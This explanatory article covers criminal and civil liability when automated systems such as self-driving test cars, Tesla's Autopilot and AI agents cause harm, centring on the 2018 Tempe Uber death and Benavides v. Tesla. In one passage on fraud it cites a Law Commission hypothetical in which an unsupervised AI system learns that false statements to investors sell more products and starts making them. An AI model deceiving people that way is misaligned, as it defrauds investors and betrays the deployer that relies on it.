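# Criminal and civil liability when supervised automation and AI agents cause harm

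## What criminal and civil liability each require

Criminal liability exposes a person or company to punishment by the state, while civil liability obliges them to pay for harm they have done to someone else. Either can arise when an automated system causes harm while a person should be supervising it. The system may be a car, an autopilot, a trading algorithm or an AI agent, which is an AI system that itself takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, to pursue a goal someone has set.

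On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and the family's lawyer did not disclose the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*).

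Criminal and civil liability were handled separately in this case, as they usually are. Uber's settlement did not protect Vasquez from prosecution, and a company that escapes prosecution can still owe the victims money. A public prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, whatever the family wants, while the family decides whether to sue and can settle privately. The main overlap is punitive damages, which American juries can award in civil cases to punish the defendant, in addition to compensating the victim.

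AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, as *AI and the Law* (2025) points out. The paper is by the Law Commission, the public body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. Any liability for the harm has to fall on a person or company, and the Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases where no person or company is liable.

### What each side must prove

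A crime normally has two parts, a wrongful act (actus reus) and a culpable state of mind (mens rea). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to AI and criminal liability for practising lawyers, starts from the same two parts. If the offence involves a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant caused it. The prosecutor must prove each of these elements beyond reasonable doubt.

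The requirement of a wrongful act is harder to apply to a supervisor, the person whose task is to watch, approve or stop the system, because the usual complaint is that the supervisor did nothing. American lawyers often begin with the *Model Penal Code*, which Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* describes as having no legal force of its own, though many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part. Under the Code, a failure to act is by itself a crime only if the offence covers omissions or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A passer-by who sees a driverless car heading for a pedestrian has no such duty, but a safety driver very probably does. It is much less settled whether the user of an AI agent owes strangers a duty to monitor it.

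Negligence is the most common kind of civil claim for accidental harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonable person in that position. The breach must also have caused a foreseeable loss. The claimant need only prove this on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not, and the defendant's state of mind is mostly irrelevant.

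Both lists include causation. The Law Commission breaks it into two steps: the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A defendant can also argue that an unconnected event broke the chain. For a supervisor, the "but for" step depends on whether an attentive person would have had the time and means to stop the machine. This step can be even harder to prove against a developer (the firm that designed or built the system), because if nobody knows why a system produced an output, it is hard to show that better training or testing would have prevented it.

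Civil courts have some room to help a claimant overcome that obstacle. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of lawyers and academics, issued a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues). According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary in *AI liability*, the statement suggests that a court could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty. It also cites *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, a 2002 case in which science could not establish "but for" causation and the court accepted a material increase in the risk of injury instead. A prosecutor can't count on such help, because the defendant gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt about the cause.

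### The four mental states

The most influential part of the Model Penal Code is its ranking of guilty states of mind. The table gives the Code's definition of each state as it applies to a result, such as a death.

| Mental state | What the prosecutor must show | An automation example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result was the person's conscious object | A man programs a drone to fly into a rival |
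| Knowledge | The person was aware that the result was practically certain | A plant manager restarts a robot arm to keep production moving, aware that a technician is in its path and that it will hit them |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave | A safety driver has seen the car miss pedestrians all week, thinks about it, and watches a film anyway |
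| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | A safety driver watches a film and it never occurs to them that the car might miss someone |

The two safety drivers behave identically but differ in awareness, so evidence of earlier warnings often matters most. Just Security describes *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose two large dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs, and she had admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. The state's supreme court held that the mental element for murder there was awareness of endangering someone's life, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that she wanted the death or thought it likely. The dogs are a fair analogy for an AI agent with a record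 of misbehaving, at least in that an owner who carries on after repeated warnings will struggle to claim ignorance.

The requirement of a gross deviation also separates criminal negligence from civil negligence. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds may well have breached a duty of care, and so owe damages, without doing anything a jury would call a gross deviation.

Under the Code's default rule, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness if the text of an offence names no mental state. Carelessness is enough to convict only if the legislature says so or requires no mental state at all, as it mostly does for minor violations.

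### Why the kind of harm decides so much

Legislatures in many countries have made negligent killing a crime. Arizona charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Britain goes further with the offence of causing death by careless driving, which requires only that the driving fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, even if the lapse is not gross.

The US federal hacking statute, as published on govinfo, applies to people who break into computers "knowingly" or "intentionally". Fraud offences typically require knowledge that a statement is false, or at least recklessness about it. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors with no human check. The system learns that false statements sell more of the company's products and starts making them. English law makes it a crime to induce an investment by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement,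 but no employee knew about any particular one. Recklessness would require that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which may be hard to prove if false statements seemed unlikely beforehand. There may therefore be no crime, even though investors lost money.

A supervisor who stops paying attention while a machine runs someone over may face prison. If the same inattention lets the machine empty a stranger's bank account or enter a computer system without permission, the supervisor will often face only a civil claim, because nobody had the state of mind that the crime requires.

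A developer whose customer commits a crime with its product is even further removed from criminal liability, because helping someone else's crime generally requires intending that the crime succeed. Knowing about the crime and being indifferent to it is usually not enough. Just Security gives the example of FedEx, which US prosecutors indicted in 2014 for carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial.

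### The civil routes to payment

Negligence liability also has a gap. Suppose, in another of the Law Commission's examples, that a household robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Its makers had tested it exhaustively and followed every standard. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a machine that shares a room with a baby might obviously hurt it, so the makers would do better to argue that they took every reasonable precaution and therefore breached no duty. If that defence succeeds, a negligence claim fails regardless of how badly the child is hurt.

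Product liability partly fills the gap by holding makers liable for defective designs, manufacturing flaws and inadequate warnings. American courts impose strict liability for manufacturing flaws, so the maker pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care. For design and warning claims, courts usually apply something closer to a negligence test, such as whether a safer design was practicable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for many AI failures. A developer would surely reply that choosing the data is part of designing the product.

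The route is also narrow in England, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies only where the AI is part of a physical product. The family with the robot could therefore use the Act, but a person harmed by similar software running as an online service generally could not. The Law Commission is reviewing product liability, including how the law treats software.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer is not at fault. It requires a human wrongdoer. A hospital is liable for a radiologist who uses diagnostic software carelessly, but not vicariously liable for the software itself, which isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong. English law also recognises non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's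 view that an NHS trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in another firm's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to claim a contribution from the developer.

### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the mental state of people who work for it. Under US federal law, almost any employee's crime can make the company guilty, if the employee committed it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted that principle in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. But homicide is mostly a matter of state law, and in many states a company is guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager took part in it or tolerated it.

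The older English rule was narrower still. A company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The rule worked tolerably against small family businesses but badly against large companies, whose leaders seldom commit the offence themselves. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in December 2023. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Whether someone counts as a senior manager depends on their influence over decisions, whatever their job title, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The law firm Willkie lists computer misuse and health and safety law among the areas now covered.

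Even under the American rule, a company's software alone can't make it guilty of a crime that requires knowledge, because some person must have had the required state of mind. This makes the investor example awkward for prosecutors. The exceptions are offences with no mental element and a few that legislatures wrote specifically for organisations.

Besides prosecutions and private lawsuits, a securities, aviation or road-safety regulator can seek a civil penalty, which goes to the state, not the victim. The regulator generally needs to meet only the civil standard of proof, and under many rules it need not prove intent or harm, so missing safety controls can be enough. A civil penalty does not involve prison. A single accident can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit and a civil penalty, each against a different defendant.

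### Roles, and three kinds of supervision

Four roles recur in the cases. The developer designed or built the system, and is called the manufacturer when the system is a physical product. The deployer is the firm that puts the system into use, such as an airline, a bank or a hospital. The supervisor watches the system, approves its actions or stops it, and the user gives it its task. One person or firm can hold several of these roles, and the user of an AI agent is very often its supervisor too. Supervision alone doesn't take an agent outside this scheme. Herbosch counts partly supervised systems as AI agents, arguing that a workable liability regime has to cover them.

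In practice, several firms may develop a single system. The Law Commission describes a diagnostic tool in which one company supplies a general-purpose model, another adapts it to the medical task and a third prepares the data. The healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time but had little say in its design. The data firm has no contact with patients, though its work may have affected every diagnosis. The Taskforce thinks that the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, but that the maker of a narrow application may well owe one. A&O Shearman notes that this could leave application makers facing claims from customers while their suppliers accept no liability.

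Supervision comes in three kinds, and the differences affect what a court can blame someone for.

A supervisor may have to approve each diagnosis the system drafts or command it proposes before it takes effect. The approval is itself an act, so a prosecutor or claimant can point to a definite decision and need not argue that the supervisor had a duty to intervene.

A supervisor may instead monitor a system that acts unless they stop it, as safety drivers and pilots do. Any fault is then normally an omission, and much depends on how many seconds the supervisor had to intervene.

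Or the supervisor may review what the system did afterwards, for example by reading a sample of a chatbot's conversations. Reviewing can't prevent harm that has already happened, so it is hard to say that a careless reviewer caused the first accident. But it does give notice, so a manager who reads the log, sees the error and lets the system carry on has moved from the bottom row of the table towards the one above it.

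All three kinds suffer from what the Law Commission calls automation complacency: as a system improves and asks less of its operator, the operator starts to assume that it is infallible and pays less attention. A deployer can predict this, so its choice of supervision can itself be a fault, however well the supervisor performed. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's statement, which makes civil liability depend partly on the supervision that someone "should have" exercised. A firm that reviews an agent's purchases once a month, when a reasonable firm would have approved each one, can be negligent even if its reviewer missed nothing.

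## Prosecuting the person who was meant to be watching

To convict a supervisor of a negligent killing, a prosecutor has to prove a duty to watch the machine, a failure to watch it, a gross departure from reasonable care, and a causal link to the death. The duty is usually the easiest to prove. On 18 July 1947, an American army fighter flying on autopilot collided with a small Aeronca Cub over Wauseon, Ohio, killing both people in the Cub. In the resulting suit against the US government, *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed ruled that those in charge of a plane "under robot control" must keep a proper and constant lookout. The case was civil, but prosecutors now rely on much the same duty.

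A safety driver's duty is clearer still, because watching is the job. Uber expected its operators to monitor the road and the driving system, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, does not assign blame, and claimants cannot use its reports as evidence in civil damages cases.

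In *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Rafaela Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that she was not driving the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, though they accepted that her job was to monitor it.

### The crash in Tempe

The Volvo had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

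The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that the car would brake violently for false alarms. The pause also gave the operator time to take over, though nothing alerted her that it had begun. When it ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within the braking limit Uber had set. Uber had designed the car to slow gradually and sound an alarm in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

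The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash with its system switched on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

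Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Previously, one operator watched the road while the other took notes on the system's behaviour. After the change, one person did both, using a tablet on the dashboard for the notes. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the footage.

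### The evidence of inattention

Those same cameras supplied most of the evidence against Vasquez. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch where the crash later happened. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her last downward look began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 pm until 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58 pm.

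Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it. By the time of her plea, her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone resting on her knee (New Hampshire Public Radio 2023). No jury decided which account was true. She was not looking at the road in either one, but a supervisor who is reading her employer's messages can shift some of the blame to the employer.

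Uber was both a possible defendant and the main source of technical evidence. Its software was proprietary, so the police and federal investigators needed the company to share its findings. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that an Uber program manager phoned the lead detective to warn him that Vasquez might take too much of the blame, and that he should not count on Uber to be fully forthcoming. The defence lawyers Kratter and Morrison went further and alleged that Uber had steered the investigation. Whether or not that is true, investigators did depend on Uber, and the same problem will recur wherever the firm that runs a system also keeps its logs.

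### Whether the lapse was gross

Negligent homicide required a gross deviation from reasonable care. Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had invited the grand jury to compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when the proper comparison was with someone monitoring an automated one.

Monitoring an automated car, unlike driving one, gives a person almost nothing to do until an emergency. The NTSB described humans as "very poor" at this kind of monitoring and classed Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Wired reports that Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine. The real number was probably higher, since checks were rare.

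But the legal standard is the conduct of a reasonable operator, and a common failing can still be unreasonable. The timing also weakens the defence. The cabin camera recorded Vasquez taking out a phone and putting it at the bottom of the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, while the car was still parked in Uber's garage. Boredom with a smoothly running machine may explain why she kept looking at the phone, but not why she put it there before the drive.

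### Whether watching would have saved Herzberg

The Volvo came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the point of impact, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view from there. It estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect her and start to respond, and would "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Kratter and Morrison pointed out that "likely" leaves room for doubt. They also noted that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, which by their calculation left Vasquez only 1.8 seconds to see Herzberg and react.

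That subtraction understates the time she had, because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. With the braking force that police measured at the scene, a car doing 44 mph stops in roughly 70 feet. The Volvo would have taken about 2.7 seconds to cover the other 173 feet, and Vasquez could have started braking at any point in that time. The car didn't necessarily have to stop, since in Volvo's simulations slowing down often gave the pedestrian time to walk clear.

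Darkness was not much of an excuse either. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, an officer driving the Volvo slowly towards the spot could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. Prosecutors could probably have proved causation, although the defence could have told a jury that Tempe's police chief initially said the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving.

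### Why prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote on 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She also doubted that the collision video accurately depicted what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the file back to Maricopa County for its prosecutors to consider other charges. No prosecutor published a comparison of Uber's conduct with Vasquez's.

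Uber's self-driving division had disabled the Volvo's braking and removed the second operator, and it had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The most useful evidence of a guilty mind was probably an email that Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, sent to executives and lawyers five days before the crash. According to Wired, Miller complained that some drivers seemed poorly trained and that they had damaged cars nearly every other day in February, and he urged the company to put a second operator back in each car.

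An executive who read that email and did nothing for a year would look reckless, but five days is a short time to ignore a warning. In many states, prosecutors would also have had to trace the offence to Uber's board or a senior manager. Each of Uber's decisions had a technical or practical rationale, and different people may well have made them. Proving that one person looked down for five seconds is much easier than proving that a particular executive grossly departed from reasonable care. That may be why Polk did not charge Uber, though she never confirmed it.

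Uber's faults gave Vasquez no defence either, because criminal law does not divide guilt into percentages. Two people can each be fully guilty of causing the same death. Someone else's negligence is normally a defence only if it broke the chain of causation, though it can still affect the sentence.

### The plea

A grand jury indicted Vasquez on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty in September (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*). She faced four to eight years in prison. In 2021 her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury, arguing that the first had not heard that Uber had disabled Volvo's braking system or removed the second operator.

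Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment before trial, on 28 July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses but did not set the amount. At the hearing, her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that because Uber had sent her out without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

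Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which Arizona defines as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. On paper, that is an admission of a worse state of mind than negligent homicide requires, but endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea let prosecutors avoid the argument about seconds and braking distances, and it let Vasquez avoid a homicide conviction and the risk of prison. As a result, no court ruled on whether a person monitoring an automated car should be held to a driver's standard of care.

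### Other drivers

Kevin Aziz Riad appears to have been the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in a car with a partially automated driving system (Krisher and Dazio, 2022). On 29 December 2019 his Tesla, running on Autopilot, left a freeway in Gardena, California, went through a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing two people. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. A Tesla engineer testified that no one had applied the brakes (The Truth About Cars, *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*). The engineer also testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel.

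Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which in California means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but the judge gave him probation (CarAdvice, *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*). He was later ordered to pay $23,000 in restitution (Fortune, 2023).

Police and prosecutors in Pennsylvania, Japan, China and Germany have investigated drivers in comparable cases.

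| Case | What the driver did | Charge | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschaffenburg area, Germany, 2012: two deaths | Lost consciousness after a stroke while lane-keeping software kept the car on the road | None | No conviction |
| Tempe, Arizona, 2018: one death | Looked down towards a phone | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
| Tomei Expressway, Japan, 2018: one death | Dozed off with Tesla's Autopilot on | Negligent driving causing death and injury | Convicted in 2020; three years' imprisonment, suspended for five years |
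| Gardena, California, 2019: two deaths | Did not brake for a red light | Two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence | No contest plea; two years' probation, 90 days' house arrest, community service, restitution |
| Philadelphia, 2024: two deaths | Allegedly drove drunk with Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system on | Homicide by vehicle while under the influence, among others | Police filed charges in September 2024 |
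| Hangzhou, China, 2025: no deaths | Slept drunk in the passenger seat, having fitted a device to defeat the car's driver monitoring | Dangerous driving | Convicted; a month and a half in detention and a fine |

The drunk-driving cases are the least informative about automation, because drunk driving is a crime in an ordinary car too and the software only gives the defendant an excuse. China's Supreme People's Court rejected that excuse in early 2026 by publishing the Hangzhou case as a guiding case, which lower courts should follow in similar disputes. The court reasoned that a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver, even from the passenger seat.

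The Japanese and German cases are more useful because neither driver could watch the road when he crashed. The Japanese driver was asleep, but he was at fault because he had felt drowsy earlier and kept driving. The German driver's stroke gave him no chance to stop, and the software kept his car on the road while he was unconscious, until it hit a mother and her child. A supervisor's incapacity is therefore a defence only if they could not have foreseen it. Much the same reasoning applies to Vasquez, who made her choice about the phone before she set off.

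### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and by extension its makers, at the expense of the nearest operator. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

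Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety experts feared that charging only the person behind the wheel in the Tempe case would leave out her employer, the car's designers and the people who built a dangerous road. In the Gardena case, one victim's spouse blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla, though she also thought probation was too lenient, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023).

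The obvious reply is that these drivers had accepted a duty and broke it in ways anyone would recognise as wrong. Vasquez had completed a three-week training programme and knew the phone rule. She also had an unobstructed view, working brakes and a couple of seconds to use them, which is much more control than Elish's argument supposes. The driver near Aschaffenburg, who had no control, was never convicted. On the evidence of these cases, prosecutors do not simply prosecute whoever was nearest to the machine.

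The crumple-zone argument is stronger as an objection to the failure to prosecute Uber. Uber knew its operators were looking at their phones because it kept catching them. It responded with a poster, extra training and dismissals, while removing the second operator, whose presence had made the rule against using phones easier to keep. Google had run into the same problem in 2013, when employees testing its cars typed on their phones and slept while the cars were on the highway, and it ended the experiment within weeks. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators, which it could have done before anyone died, and installed cameras that raise an alert within seconds if the driver looks away.

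Tesla's record supports a similar complaint. Six months after Aziz Riad was sentenced, the company recalled more than two million cars to fix a defective system for checking that drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. Criminal courts have left civil juries to decide how much of the blame belongs to the makers. In 2025, one such jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in Florida.

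Elish's critics and supporters can therefore both be right about Tempe. Vasquez deserved some punishment, but the decision not to charge Uber needed an explanation that nobody gave. Prosecuting her also did little to make later test drives safer, since the threat of dismissal had already failed to keep operators off their phones.

The hardest case for both sides would be a sober supervisor who was looking in the right direction and still missed the failure. Aziz Riad comes closest, since nobody has shown that he was drunk or on a phone, but he entered a plea, so no jury decided his case. A person who approves an AI agent's two-hundredth command of the day without properly reading it would be closer to Aziz Riad's position than to Vasquez's.

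## How juries divide damages between drivers, pilots and manufacturers

Unlike a criminal court, a civil jury can split the blame, and decide for instance that a driver was two-thirds responsible for a death and the carmaker one-third. This is comparative fault. The jury puts a figure on the claimant's whole loss and gives each party a percentage of the blame, and the percentages add up to 100. Where each party pays only for its own part, the sum it owes is:

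payment = total damages × the party's share of the fault

Suppose a claimant has lost $10 million, and the jury puts 30 percent of the blame on a manufacturer and 70 percent on a driver. The manufacturer owes $3 million. If the driver has no money or insurance, the claimant never receives the other $7 million.

Joint liability shifts that risk to the defendants. The claimant can collect the whole $10 million from the manufacturer, which must then try to recover $7 million from the driver. Manufacturers can usually pay and drivers often can't, so the choice between the two rules can matter more than the jury's percentages. Florida abolished joint liability for most accident claims in 2006. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering.

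A claimant's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate his damages. In California, a driver who was 67 percent to blame for his own injuries can still recover 33 percent of his loss. In most states he would recover nothing because he was more than half to blame.

### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot would not go above 45 mph on that road, so he pressed the accelerator to reach 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out these facts before the trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment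 and Daubert Motions* (2025).

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, covering that distance takes about 11 seconds, several times as long as Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe. The plaintiffs sued him separately and settled, so Tesla was the only defendant when the case reached a jury in Miami.

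In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Dividing the first two sums by 0.33 gives the full losses:

- Benavides Leon's estate: $19.47 million ÷ 0.33 = $59 million
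- Angulo: $23.1 million ÷ 0.33 = $70 million
- Together: $42.57 million ÷ 0.33 = $129 million

McGee's 67 percent share of the $129 million was $86.43 million. The claimants had already settled with McGee and could not collect any of his share from Tesla. Under joint liability, Tesla might have had to pay most of that share in addition to its own.

The formula does not apply to punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed. The jury assigned McGee twice as much blame as Tesla, but he faced no punitive damages because he was no longer a defendant.

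### Why McGee's admission did not clear Tesla

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and asked Bloom to end the case before trial, but she refused. Under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes, and a defect need only be a substantial factor in causing it.

The legal definition of a defect also worked against Tesla. Florida courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product, when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A maker therefore has to plan for foreseeable misuse, but does not have to make misuse impossible. McGee's admission proved that he had been careless,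 but the jury still had to decide whether Tesla should have foreseen that kind of carelessness and done more about it.

The most damaging evidence came from the car's logs. Autopilot monitored driver attention by sensing pressure on the steering wheel. After three ignored warnings it shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often cleared them by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive, and he was back on Autopilot in two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash he had already struck out once and was one chime away from a second strikeout.

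The claimants' engineering expert, Alan Moore, argued that a strikeout should have locked McGee out of Autopilot for a week. Tesla replied that a week's ban would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether he would have been locked out that night. Bloom found the reply persuasive but thought the jury should weigh it. She also saw no contradiction in Moore's theory, because either the threat of a ban would have made McGee more careful, or he would have kept misusing Autopilot and probably lost it. Tesla later adopted a week's suspension, which made it harder to argue that the idea was useless.

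The second alleged defect was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit road with two undivided lanes. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads. The claimants pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and that in 2017 the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers. Tesla answered that under the engineering standard for this kind of system, the driver decides where to use it.

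Tesla's marketing mattered mainly to the claim that it had failed to warn drivers properly. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla said that everyone knows not to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's claims, but this did not matter because the test of obviousness depends on a reasonable person. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

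The driver had also never read the manual, which would normally defeat a claim about its warnings. Bloom let the claim go ahead because the claimants' other expert, Mary Cummings, said the electronic manual was hard to access. The messages on the car's screen did not defeat the claim against Tesla either. Bloom classed them as instructions rather than warnings because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning the risk of death.

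Two of the claims failed before trial. The claimants could not sue over Tesla's misleading statements themselves because they had never relied on those statements. They also argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, much as Herbosch proposes for inadequate training data. Bloom rejected this argument because they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the design Tesla intended. If other courts agree, claimants will usually have to argue that the design of AI software was defective, and will lose the advantage of strict liability for manufacturing defects.

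Causation was the weakest part of the claimants' case. Moore conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without it. A prosecutor with that evidence would have had serious trouble proving that Autopilot caused the death, but the claimants needed only to show that this was more likely than not. McGee's logs probably helped them more than any general study of complacency would have.

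### What Tesla is asking the appeal court to do

After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Before the trial, it had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

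Business groups supported the appeal in July 2026 in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They and Tesla argue that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida juries must judge a design by what was technically possible when the maker built the product, and no car then had all three features the claimants wanted: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, cameras to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking.

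The braking argument is a good one, because a car that brakes for things beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and risk being hit from behind. The same worry led Uber to build a pause into its software. Tesla's expert ran tests at night, at about the speed of McGee's car, to show that warning and braking systems of the time could not handle a parked car seen from the side. Bloom admitted those tests but excluded others done in daylight at 25 mph.

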